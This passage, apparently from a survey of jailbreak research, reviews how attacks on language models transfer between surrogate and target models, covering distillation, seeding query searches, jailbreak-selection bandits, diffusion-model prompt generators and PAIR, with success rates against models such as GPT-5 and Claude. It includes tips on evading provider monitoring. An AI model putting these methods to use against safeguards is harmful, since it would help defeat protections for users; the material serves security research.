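Hayase and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer best between models of similar size. Their results fit this badly, because the 13B model is closer in size to the 7B model than to the 33B model, in both difference and ratio. Something other than size must set the 7B model apart, but the experiment doesn't show what. All three models are fine-tuned versions of Llama 1, so an attacker can't count on a surrogate just because it comes from the target's family.

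### Shared internal representations

If family and size don't settle the matter, an attacker or a defender would like a measure that does. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, propose one based on how models represent text internally. At each layer, a language model holds a long list of numbers for every token it has read. Two models' lists can't be compared directly, because the models may differ in size and arrange the same information differently. Angell and colleagues instead compare which prompts each model treats as alike:

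1. They give both models the same 10,000 harmless instructions and record the list of numbers for the last token of each, four-fifths of the way through the layers.
2. For each instruction, they find the 100 others whose lists are closest to it in that model.
3. They count the neighbour pairs that appear in both models and divide by the number that appear in at least one.

If two models share half of their 100 neighbours for every instruction, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Neighbours chosen at random would give about 0.005. The instructions are harmless so that the measure doesn't depend on how either model refuses.

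Angell and colleagues then tested jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 known jailbreak techniques with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. The researchers measured a prompt's strength by its average score on the source model, and counted the prompt as a success on the target if at least one of its ten answers there scored 0.5 or higher.

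For each pair of models, they calculated the probability that a prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than one that fails on the target. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source doesn't predict success on the target. The prediction was always good among highly similar models but varied from good to poor among dissimilar ones, so a low similarity score doesn't rule out transfer.

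The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives just 15 distinct pairs. Three of the six are 70B versions of Llama 3, so the most similar pairs are likely to be closely related models. Angell and colleagues also chose the layer that best predicted transfer, which makes the measure look somewhat better than it would on new models.

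The main difficulty in applying this result to hybrid attacks is that the prompts vary so much. Some of the 33 techniques work on most models and others on almost none, and some requests are easier to get answered than others. A source model can therefore predict success on the target well just by separating strong techniques from weak ones. Ranking suffixes that differ by a single token is much harder, and a high score in this experiment doesn't show that a surrogate can do it.

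### Making a surrogate more similar

A correlation between similarity and transfer could also have a common cause, such as two developers using the same safety data. Angell and colleagues therefore tried changing the similarity directly through distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). The teacher was the target of the later attack, and the student was the surrogate. The three teacher and student pairs, each drawn from two different model families, were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 14B.

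In October 2023, Shah, Sharma and colleagues had already proposed training a surrogate on the target's behaviour to make attacks on language models transfer better. They called the method LoFT, short for local proxy fine-tuning, and retraining in PAL is a version of the same idea that runs during the search. Angell and colleagues sent the target only harmless instructions, so a provider looking for harmful requests would find none at this stage. They sent 52,000 instructions and mixed the replies with 5,120 of the student's own refusals so that the student wouldn't lose its safety training.

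Similarity rose quickly in all three pairs and then levelled off. It rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for the Gemma and Qwen pair, and by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two. After distillation, jailbreaks that were strong on the student also worked better on the teacher. This was true of both the fixed collection of prompts and new suffixes that Angell and colleagues optimised on the student with GCG, and the improvement was greater for larger students.

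This is better evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters changed the surrogate and left the target alone. Two problems remain:

- *Which prompts count.* Angell and colleagues averaged over the prompts that passed a strength threshold on the student, and distillation can change which prompts pass. If the extra refusal training made the student harder to jailbreak, the prompts that still passed would be stronger ones, which transfer better to any target.
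- *What caused the gain.* Similarity and transfer didn't rise in step during training. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. Distilling from some third model and attacking the same target would show how much of the gain came from resembling the target.

When Angell and colleagues trained a 3B Llama model on the replies of an 8B model from the same family, the similarity score barely changed. This may be because both models had already learned from the same data. Distillation therefore seems most useful to an attacker whose available surrogates are unlike the target.

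### Which way attacks transfer

The similarity score is the same in both directions, but transfer often isn't. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer in both directions among four open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and the 20B and 120B versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The attack uses invented conversations rather than suffixes. A language model writes a conversation that leads up to the harmful request, a judge model scores the target's reply from 0 to 5, and the better conversations become examples for the next attempt.

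They then replayed the successful conversations on the other three models. The table gives the percentage that scored at least 4, the score that the judge's instructions define as a nearly complete set of harmful instructions. The last row is the column average.

| Conversations found on | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 16 | 64 | 2 |
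| gpt-oss-20B | 82 | – | 70 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | 8 | – | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70 | 72 | 46 | – |
| Average | 81 | 32 | 60 | 11 |

Conversations from the 70B Llama model worked 92% of the time on Qwen3-8B, while those from smaller models rarely worked on gpt-oss-120B. Much of this difference reflects how easy each target is to jailbreak by any method. Qwen3-8B answered 32.6% of harmful requests with no jailbreak and all of them with existing human-written jailbreaks. For gpt-oss-120B, those rates were 0% and 8%. The 92% success rate therefore reflects how easy Qwen3-8B is to jailbreak more than how closely Llama resembles it.

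Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that attacks found on stronger models tend to work on weaker ones, and they recommend large open models as surrogates. Their table only partly supports this. Conversations from gpt-oss-120B, the hardest model to jailbreak, did worse on Qwen3-8B and Llama than those from either other source. They did best on gpt-oss-20B, where they succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 16% and 8% for those from the other two families.

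### Surrogates from the target's own developer

Conversations transferred better between the two gpt-oss models than from unrelated models to either of them. Conversations from the 20B version worked on the 120B version 24% of the time, compared with 2% for those from Qwen and 6% for those from Llama. The target is the same in each comparison, so its general weakness can't explain the gap. When the 20B version was the target, conversations from the 120B version worked four to nine times as often as those from unrelated models. These results cover only one pair of models from one developer, and the 120B version was also the judge throughout, which may have introduced a bias.

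The advantage may not extend to every kind of related model or attack. Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, studied attackers who put the same request to several models and need only one to comply. They attacked each model separately, so their figures show whether the same requests succeed on related models, not whether the same prompt does. Two sizes of LLaVA 1.6, an open model that reads images as well as text, complied with 18.2% and 37.6% of requests, and at least one of them complied with 41.1%. Both therefore complied with 14.7%, which implies a correlation of about 0.42 between success on the two models. The same calculation for six pairs of models from different families, tested on another set of requests, gives correlations from 0.13 to 0.44. By this measure, the two LLaVA models were no more alike than some unrelated pairs.

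The two experiments may have produced different results because a surrogate from the same developer mainly helps with the wording of an attack. Two models with the same safety training may refuse or comply with the same phrasings, even if they aren't unusually alike in which topics they will discuss. But the experiments also used different models and attacks, so this is a guess.

### Transfer to closed frontier models

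Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also took 40 conversations that had received the top score of 5 on gpt-oss-120B and replayed them unchanged on five closed models. A score of 0 means the reply was a full refusal or a safe answer.

| Closed target | Scored at least 4 | Scored 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 4 of 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 2 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 26 of 40 |
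| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 25 of 40 |

These rates are much higher than those of Hofer and colleagues, whose suffixes from small open models worked on GPT-5 less than 1% of the time. Hofer and colleagues had a different goal, hijacking an agent, but the kind of attack probably matters too, because any capable model can follow a persuasive conversation, while a string of odd tokens may exploit quirks of one model.

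OpenAI made the surrogate, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5, but this shared developer probably doesn't explain the high success rates on the two targets, since Google's Gemini 3 Flash was as vulnerable as GPT-5. To test whether the shared developer mattered, the researchers would have had to replay conversations from an unrelated source, such as Llama, on the same closed models.

The low rates on the Claude models are just as hard to interpret. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute them to better safety training at Anthropic, Claude's developer, which would make the models hard to attack by any method. Alternatively, gpt-oss-120B may be a poor stand-in for Claude, as Vicuna seemed to be for Claude 2 in 2023. Running the same conversation search directly against the Claude models would distinguish these cases. If it often succeeded, the poor match would explain the low rates, and if it also failed,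 the Claude models would be harder to attack.

The search on gpt-oss-120B also used only the model's replies, not its weights, so an attacker could run it against a closed model through its interface. As in the work of Nurlanov and colleagues, open weights helped by letting the researchers search unobserved. A hybrid attack gets a different kind of help from its surrogate, which scores candidates between queries.

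### Why related surrogates are a special case

Sitawarin and colleagues give two reasons to expect open models to remain useful surrogates. Many open models learned from the same web text as closed models or started from the same base model, and many developers train open models on the answers of closed ones, which gives attackers free distilled surrogates. Open and closed models should therefore be similar in general, but the measurements suggest that the degree of similarity varies widely.

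A surrogate from the target's own developer exists only if that developer publishes the weights of some models while selling access to closed ones. If the gpt-oss result holds more widely, most of the added risk from such a release is to the developer's own closed models. Results for gpt-oss against GPT-5 are then weak evidence of how the same release affects Claude's security, or of how well a Llama model would work as a surrogate for GPT-5.

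A distilled surrogate owes part of its usefulness to the queries used to train it. Angell and colleagues' attacker would first send the target 52,000 harmless instructions. That is about twice the budget that PAL allows for a single request, but one distilled model could then be used for any number of requests. Almost any open model of reasonable size might work as the student. If so, publishing another would add little to what attackers can already build, unless it is large enough to make a better student.

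Distillation would also miss anything the provider has placed outside the model. A student trained on the target's answers to harmless instructions learns nothing about a separate classifier that blocks harmful prompts or replies. Angell and colleagues recommend such classifiers because they think safety training alone can't remove a weakness that comes from how models represent text.

Angell and colleagues replayed their jailbreaks on the target without any further queries, so their experiment doesn't show whether a distilled surrogate would also rank token swaps better during a search. The nearest evidence comes from PAL, where retraining brought no clear gain.

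## Experiments that start the query search from earlier successes

A surrogate that ranks token swaps badly can still help before the first query. The attacker finds an input that works elsewhere and uses it as the seed for the query search on the target. Seeding was the most reliable use of a surrogate against image classifiers, and PAL's starting suffix may explain part of its lead over RAL.

A seed can come from three places:

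- *An open model.* The attacker optimises a suffix on an open-weight model and then continues the search on the target.
- *An easier request.* The attacker finds a suffix that gets the target to answer one request and reuses it for a harder request on the same target.
- *A generator trained in advance.* The attacker runs a model that produces candidate prompts for any request and tries them on the target.

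Only the first and third can show a benefit from open weights. An attacker with no open-weight model can still reuse suffixes from easier requests. To show a benefit, a search that starts from an open model's suffix therefore has to do better than searches that start from filler and from suffixes the attacker can get from the target itself.

### Seeds from an easier request

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) call this second kind of seeding self-transfer in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They place the harmful request inside a template they wrote by hand and tuned on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. They then add a 25-token suffix and improve it by random search. Each step changes a few neighbouring tokens, queries the target once, and keeps the change if it makes the target more likely to open its reply with a word of agreement. For self-transfer,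 they start this search from a suffix that has already worked on an easier request.

They tested 50 requests on each model and counted a reply as a success only when GPT-4, acting as judge, gave it the top score of 10. R2D2 is a model trained to resist GCG.

| Target | Template alone | Template and random search | Template, random search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 50% | 100% |
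| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 8% | not reported | 12% |

On Llama-2-7B, changing only the starting point doubled the success rate. (The paper's running text gives 48% for random search instead of 50%, a difference of one request.) Self-transfer also made the search much shorter. With it, most requests needed fewer than 200 steps on the open models whose progress the paper plots, and fewer than one in ten needed 4,000. Each step is one query, so for most requests, starting from an open model's seed could save at most about 200 queries.

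The attacker still has to find the first suffix without an earlier success to start from, and an open model could reduce the number of queries this takes. But the attacker only has to do this once. If the first suffix takes 5,000 queries and the attacker has 50 requests, it adds an average of 100 queries per request.

Self-transfer reached 100% on Llama-2-7B without a surrogate, while PAL had reached 48% and RAL 26% on the same model. The two papers used different judges, and a good template accounts for some of the difference, but the judging alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. RAL started from scratch on every request, so PAL's lead over it in the ablation partly reflects the value of having any seed.

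Self-transfer needs at least one success to start from and a signal to guide the search, which here was the log-probability of a single token. On R2D2 it barely improved on the template, while a different template succeeded on 90% of requests with no search. An open model, Vicuna, made a small contribution by writing the example reply in the new template.

The full attack also worked on closed models that returned log-probabilities. It raised the success rate from 28% with the template alone to 96% on GPT-4 Turbo, and from 72% to 100% on GPT-4o, using a template adapted to that model. Andriushchenko and colleagues don't report random search without self-transfer for these settings, so the separate effect of self-transfer is known only for the open models.

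Anthropic's Claude models returned no log-probabilities, so the attackers could not run the search on them. Instead, they reused a suffix they had found on GPT-4 Turbo, another closed model. On Claude 3 Sonnet, a single attempt worked on 2% of requests with the template alone and on 86% with the suffix added. On Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus, the suffix failed on every request, even with 100 attempts. So a suffix from another model can matter a great deal when the target gives little feedback, and in 2024 an attacker could find one without open weights. That option depends on some provider continuing to return log-probabilities, whereas a downloaded model always provides them.

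### Seeds from another open model

Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that suffixes found on one size of Llama 2 worked to some extent on the others, but they got the best results by repeating self-transfer on each size separately. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of seed more systematically. Their method, DeGCG, splits GCG into two stages:

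1. The attacker searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply with a word of agreement, whatever the request. Liu and colleagues found that this first token is the hardest part of the usual opening phrase.
2. The attacker continues from that suffix and now optimises the whole opening phrase, which mentions the particular request.

The first stage can run on one model and the second on another. Liu and colleagues tried every combination of four open chatbots with 7 billion parameters. Each search produced one suffix for 41 requests, and they then tested it on 159 new ones. Every search had 500 steps, and the first stage could use up to 200 of them.

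The table gives success rates on the new requests. The cold start is ordinary GCG with no seed. The last column is the average over seeds from the three other models, calculated from the published figures.

| Target | Cold start | Seed found on the target itself | Seed found on another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 19.5% | 39.0% | 27.9% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 69.4% | 81.1% | 76.5% |
| Starling-LM | 81.2% | 86.2% | 84.5% |
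| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.4% | 84.3% | 82.4% |

A seed from another model added about 4 percentage points to the cold start on average, and a seed from the target itself added 9. The target's own seed, which is the right control at the same total budget, did better than the average outside seed on all four models.

The comparison is a little unfair to the outside seeds, because steps run on another model don't matter to an attacker limited by queries. With an outside seed, up to 200 of the 500 steps use no queries to the target, so the outside seeds did slightly better than a cold start with up to 40% fewer steps on the target. It is unclear how they would compare with the target's own seeds at an equal number of steps on the target.

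The differences are also less certain than they look. Judging from the published percentages, each seeded result appears to come from a single suffix, while several cold-start figures are averages over more than one. Two runs of the same search can produce suffixes of very different quality. The result is clearest for Llama-2, the hardest target, where all three outside seeds beat the cold start by 6 to 10 points.

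Seeds from models related to the target worked no better than seeds from an unrelated model. Starling and OpenChat were both built from a version of Mistral 7B, and seeds from these three models averaged 80% on each other, while seeds from the unrelated Llama-2 averaged 83% on them. A seed only has to give the search a useful starting point, so it may depend less on a close match between models than a filter does.

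The kind of seed mattered more. When Liu and colleagues ran the first stage on the whole opening phrase instead of its first token, the seed from Starling succeeded on 12.6% of requests on Llama-2, worse than the cold start's 19.5%. Starling's first-token seed reached 29.6%. A suffix fitted closely to one model's replies is probably harder to adapt.

Seeding sped up the search considerably, though the published curves show this only for Llama-2 seeded with earlier successes on the same model. The loss on the first token fell almost to zero within 100 steps, while the unseeded search's loss was still above 10. The seeded search reached its peak success rate within 300 steps, and the unseeded search hadn't caught up after 500. For seeds from other models, the published results include only the final success rates.

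None of these searches was a black-box attack, because the second stage used the target's own gradient. Liu and colleagues list the lack of tests on closed models as a limitation. A random search guided only by queries is weaker than a gradient search and might gain more from a seed, as it did on Llama-2-7B with self-transfer. But it could just as well use seeds found on the target itself.

### Rewriting suffixes in plain language

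A suffix found on one model often fails on another because it is mostly nonsense, and each model responds to nonsense differently. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Chaos*, try to transfer the useful part by turning it into ordinary language. They optimise a suffix on an open model with an improved version of GCG, then ask a second model to interpret what the suffix might mean and rewrite it and the request together as a fluent prompt. They send the target up to ten such rewrites and count the attack as successful if any of them works. They use the target's replies only to identify a successful rewrite, not to search further.

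They tested 200 requests on seven closed models, five from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. These are the average success rates:

| Attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| Request alone | 9.6% |
| Ten persuasive rewordings, no suffix | 30.3% |
| Ten suffixes from an open model, not rewritten | 42.6% |
| Ten rewrites of a suffix | 81.8% |

The rate for the rewrites ranged from 57.5% on Claude 3 Sonnet to 96% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rewriting clearly made the open model's suffixes far more useful. To find out how much the open model contributed, one would have to give the same translator the same ten attempts without a suffix, and the ablations don't include that test. They change the ingredients one at a time:

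- *Rewording the request first.* Asking the translator to rephrase the original request before the suffix goes in raised the average from 68.3% to 81.8%. This was the largest gain of any added step, and it needs neither a suffix nor a gradient.
- *Joining two suffixes.* This raised the average from 61.8% to 68.3%.
- *Interpreting before rewriting.* This raised it from 76.8% to 81.8%.
- *Changing the suffix.* On GPT-4o mini, suffixes from five different open models gave average success rates between 32.4% and 53.9%, with Llama 3.1 8B the best source.
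- *Changing the translator.* For suffixes from Vicuna-13B, also on GPT-4o mini, using Llama 3.1 8B as translator instead of Vicuna raised success from 29.5% to 46.5%.

The results depended on which suffix the translator received, so the suffix does make a difference. But suffixes from the same model varied about as much as suffixes from different models. Five suffixes from Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 42.5% to 65.5%. An attacker gains a lot by trying several suffixes and keeping the best, but this takes queries.

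The row of persuasive rewordings is the closest to a control. A language model rewrote each request using ten known persuasion techniques, and the attacker also had ten attempts. The 51-point gap between that row and the last row is an upper estimate of what the suffix adds, because the two methods also differ in their instructions to the rewriting model and in the rephrasing step.

Another result suggests that open models can help in a way that no such comparison would measure. The rewrites often asked for a particular style of answer, which Li and colleagues say nobody had previously found useful for jailbreaks. When they added that style to the hand-written template of Andriushchenko and colleagues, its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo rose from 60.5% to 73.5%. Once such an idea is published, anyone can use it without an open model, so in a test that removes the surrogate, the gain would appear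 to come from the template.

### Learning which jailbreak to use

People have published so many jailbreaks that attackers now need a way to choose among them. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, June 2026) treats this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler working out which of several slot machines pays best. For each new request, an algorithm picks one of 70 known jailbreaks at random, favouring those that have worked before, and raises or lowers that jailbreak's chances according to the result. After a learning phase of about 9,000 requests, the attacker applies what the algorithm has learned to 1,239 new requests.

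Here the search starts from a set of preferences over jailbreaks instead of a piece of text. The attacker can learn these preferences on an open model and then use them on the target, which saves about 9,000 queries. The table shows one of the algorithms' success rates on Google's Gemma 3 27B, depending on which model it learned on.

| Learned on | Success on Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B itself | about 89% |
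| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 82% |

Learning on a surrogate worked almost as well as learning on the target. The Llama model, from a different developer, predicted the larger Gemma model at least as well as the smaller Gemma models did, although Shukla and colleagues emphasise the smaller Gemma models' success. This is probably because a few jailbreaks work on most models, so almost any reasonable surrogate will identify them. The best single jailbreaks succeeded on up to 73% of requests on average across the 15 open models in the study, and 44% of requests got a harmful answer with no jailbreak.

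A surrogate should help less when the target's weaknesses are unusual, as those of the gpt-oss models seem to be. One of the strongest jailbreaks overall worked on only 6% of requests to the 20B version, while the best algorithm, learning directly on that model, reached 49%. An attacker who had learned on Gemma would probably have favoured the wrong jailbreaks for gpt-oss.

The study ran controls that use no learning queries on the target, but it reports them as averages over all the models, not alongside the surrogate results for each target. An attacker who picks among the 70 jailbreaks at random did 27 points worse than the algorithm in the table. When the algorithms had no learning phase and had to learn during the attack, those that see only the result of the jailbreak they chose did much worse. Both comparisons show that prior knowledge helps, and the surrogate results show that an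 open model can supply it.

But comparing against 9,000 queries overstates the saving, because an attacker can find a good jailbreak with fewer. Trying each of the 70 jailbreaks on 20 requests takes 1,400 queries and measures a true success rate of 80% to within about 9 points (one standard error), which is usually enough to find one of the best. Shukla and colleagues reject a similar method because an unlucky order of requests can mislead it, and in their example it picked a jailbreak that worked on only 5.1% of requests. However, they had searched for that order, and an attacker who shuffles the requests is unlikely to get it.

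The study's only test on a closed model gives little evidence of the surrogate's value. Preferences learned on Llama 3.1 8B gave a 21% success rate on xAI's Grok, and the rate varied with the time of day and the model's settings. The study gives no comparison figures for random choice, for learning on Grok directly or for requests without a jailbreak. The algorithm learns only from replies, so here too an open model's advantage is that nobody monitors the 9,000 harmful requests.

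### A generator of candidates

The third source of seeds is a model that writes adversarial prompts directly. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can give a likely reply to a prompt but can't easily give a likely prompt for a reply. A diffusion language model can do this more easily because it starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025), the attacker fixes the harmful reply they want and the model fills in a prompt that would plausibly come before it.

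The attack depends on open weights more directly than the bandit method does, because the attacker has to overwrite the reply at every generation step, which a normal chat interface doesn't allow. The researchers used LLaDA-MoE, a small open diffusion model. It generates the prompts without access to the target, and the same prompts can be tried on any model.

If a share α of the generated prompts works on the target, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

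1 − (1 − α)^N

With α = 1%, at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds 63% of the time. The researchers argue that α will rarely be zero, because the generator and the target were trained on much of the same text and so broadly match in which prompts lead to which replies. Safety training lowers α, so the attacker needs more attempts.

The control with no surrogate was Best-of-N, which sends many copies of the request with random changes to the characters, such as shuffled letters within words and altered capitalisation. Both attacks had the same number of attempts on 100 requests. The middle three rows are versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers trained to resist attacks.

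| Target | Attempts per request | Best-of-N | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 2,000 | 6% | 98% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 2,000 | 77% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 2,000 | 2% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 13% | 53% |

On the ordinary Llama 3 and the two other ordinary models tested, random changes alone succeeded on every request within 2,000 attempts, so the generator could not raise the success rate. On two of the hardened models, the generator raised it from almost zero to almost 100%.

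The GPT-5 row is the strongest evidence among these seeding experiments that an open model can help against a closed one. Both methods had the same budget, and with 100 requests a 40-point gap is far larger than chance would produce. If all requests were equally hard, the rates would imply that about 0.75% of the generator's prompts and 0.14% of the random variations worked on GPT-5, so Best-of-N would need about 540 attempts per request to match the generator's 53%. That figure is rough because the requests surely varied in difficulty.

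The control was weak, though, because Best-of-N doesn't use the target's replies to improve its next attempt, and the GPT-5 comparison didn't include an attack that does, such as TAP. The 40 points therefore measure the generator's lead over random scrambling. Its lead over the best query-only attack, given the same 100 attempts, could be much smaller.

The type of open model also mattered. With the same 100 attempts per request on GPT-5, GCG suffixes optimised on Llama 3 8B succeeded on 4% of requests, which is worse than random scrambling, a method that uses no model.

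They also tried to turn the transfer attack into a hybrid. At each step of the generation they produced several candidates and kept the one that made the target most likely to give the harmful reply. This selection did no better than spending the same computation on more unguided prompts. Unguided prompts already succeeded so often in their tests that there was little room to improve, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit on harder targets. They did not use the generated prompts as starting points for a query search like the one in self-transfer, which would be the more natural hybrid.

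They compared three diffusion models trained on about 0.6, 2.3 and 20 trillion tokens, and success on the hardened targets rose with the amount of training. The smallest also began its training as an ordinary left-to-right model, which probably made it a worse generator. Releasing a better base model could therefore strengthen the attack even though earlier ones are already public. Versions tuned to follow instructions were poor at producing prompts from replies, so the researchers suggest that developers release only those. This would help only if attackers couldn't restore the lost ability with further training, which the researchers did not test.

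## Hybrid and query-only attacks compared on closed models

The diffusion model beat Best-of-N by 40 points on GPT-5, but Best-of-N never learns from the target's replies, and an attacker without open weights can use stronger methods. Several studies have run stronger query-only attacks on closed models, and others have run attacks guided by an open surrogate. These studies compare whole methods that differ in many ways at once, so the comparisons depend heavily on what each study held equal.

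### PAIR and the model that writes the prompts

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), now a common query-only baseline. It uses a writer and a judge as well as the target:

1. The attacker tells the writer, a language model, which harmful answer they want and asks for a prompt that might produce it.
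2. The target answers the prompt without seeing any earlier attempts.
3. The judge, another model, marks the answer as a jailbreak or a failure.
4. After a failure, the writer receives the prompt, the answer and the mark, and produces an improved prompt.

For each of 100 requests, Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for up to three rounds, so no request took more than 90 queries. The last column is calculated from the published figures and includes the failed runs, counting each as 90 queries.

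| Target | Success | Queries in an average successful run | Queries per success, failed runs included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | – |

The "twenty queries" in the PAIR paper's title fairly describes many successful runs but leaves out the failures. Even with failures included, PAIR used about 120 queries per success on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, while PAL used about 14,400. PAL succeeded on a higher share of requests (70% against 51%), though the two papers used different requests and judges.

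PAIR is a query-only attack, but Chao and colleagues mostly used an open-weight model, Mixtral 8x7B, to write its jailbreaks. Mixtral did a different job from the surrogate in PAL. PAL uses its surrogate's response to a suffix to predict the target's response, whereas PAIR doesn't use Mixtral's own response to the jailbreak. PAIR only needs a model that writes well and doesn't refuse to write this kind of text, and query access is enough for that. Chao and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 as the writer, and Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5 write the attacks on itself.

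When a hybrid attack beats PAIR, the gap usually can't show how much open weights help overall, because PAIR tends to use an open model too. The gap doesn't cleanly measure the surrogate model's contribution either, unless both attacks use the same model to write prompts and the same judge. If PAIR with an open writer matches the hybrid, open weights might still be helping both. Testing this would require replacing the open writer with a closed one, whose provider may refuse to produce jailbreaks or notice the requests.

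### The same search, run on the target or on a stand-in

One comparison by Chao and colleagues keeps the method, writer and judge the same. They ran PAIR and GCG on Vicuna, collected the prompts that worked, and replayed them on the closed models. The published replay rates cover only prompts that had worked on Vicuna, so the table multiplies them by each attack's success rate on Vicuna (88% for PAIR and 56% for GCG) to make them roughly comparable with the direct attack's rates.

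| Target | PAIR run on the target | PAIR run on Vicuna, then replayed | GCG run on Vicuna, then replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | about 46% | about 32% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | about 24% | about 2% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | about 22% | about 2% |

On GPT-3.5, searching on the stand-in worked almost as well as searching on the target, and the replay needed very few queries to the closed model. Searching on the target doubled the success rate on GPT-4 and more than tripled it on Gemini. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's outputs may explain why it did best as a stand-in for GPT-3.5. An attacker could also combine the two methods by replaying the Vicuna prompts first and running PAIR on the target only for the requests that fail, much as Suya and colleagues did with Square Attack on images.

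The gap between readable prompts and suffixes has lasted. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised a single suffix on Vicuna-7B with an improved variant of GCG and replayed it on four closed models. It worked on 82% of requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo, against 30% for GCG's suffix. The improvement over GCG was small on the three newer models, where the suffix worked on only 8% of requests for GPT-4 Turbo, 6% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4% for Gemini 2 Flash.

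### Steering the writer with a stand-in's loss

PAIR's writer gets poor feedback because a yes-or-no mark is the same for a flat refusal and for an answer that almost complied. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi et al., 2025) steers the writer with a loss instead, which combines both uses of open models in one attack. A language model still rewrites the prompt in ordinary language, but the loss shows which rewrites are getting closer. If a rewrite lowers the loss from 20 to 15, the harmful reply has become about 150 times more likely, even though the visible answer may be the same refusal. The attack uses its computing on this search for each request, which Sabbaghi et al. call test-time compute.

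An attacker can't compute a loss from a closed chatbot that returns no probabilities, so they must compute it on open models. In one-shot transfer, they finish the search on the surrogate and send the result to the target. In multi-shot transfer, they send more of the prompts that the surrogate-guided search produces and check the target's answers for a success, and one is enough.

As with the diffusion model's prompts, extra attempts raise the success rate even if the prompts get no better. The gain from one-shot to multi-shot transfer therefore mostly measures what queries add to a surrogate, as does the gain from adding queries to transferred suffixes in GCQ. Measuring what the surrogate adds requires a comparison with PAIR or TAP at the same number of attempts.

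Combining several open models should make the loss a better guide, but only if the models differ. Suppose each model's loss has a correlation of c with the target's loss and of r with the other models' losses. If all the losses have the same spread, the average over m models has a correlation with the target of

c · √(m / (1 + (m − 1)r))

With c = 0.3 and r = 0.5, three models raise the correlation from 0.3 to 0.37, and adding more cannot raise it above 0.42. With r = 0.9, which might describe three fine-tuned versions of one base model, three models reach only 0.31. An attacker therefore gains more from adding one model of a new kind than from adding several variants of a model they already have. The same choice of model can also help against one target and hurt against another, as Nurlanov and colleagues found when they replaced one of their source models.

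Sabbaghi et al. claim the best success rates so far against many models trained to refuse, including models that spend extra computing on each answer to resist attacks. A lead over PAIR and TAP supports that claim for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the open surrogate contributes. Measuring that requires a comparison in which the same writer makes the same number of target queries but gets its feedback from a judge instead of the surrogate's loss. The writer could also replace the loss with a finer signal from the target itself, such as the verbal confidence that Zhang and colleagues used.

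### A 2026 attack that never adapted to its targets

*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) reports a much larger lead over PAIR, this time on closed reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The method trains a small network to choose among 17 ways of rewriting a prompt, and an assistant model such as GPT-4 does the rewriting. The network's reward comes from the target's attention, the internal weights that show how much each part of the text influences the answer. Lin and colleagues had noticed that successful jailbreaks draw less attention to harmful words in the prompt and more to harmful words in the model's reasoning.

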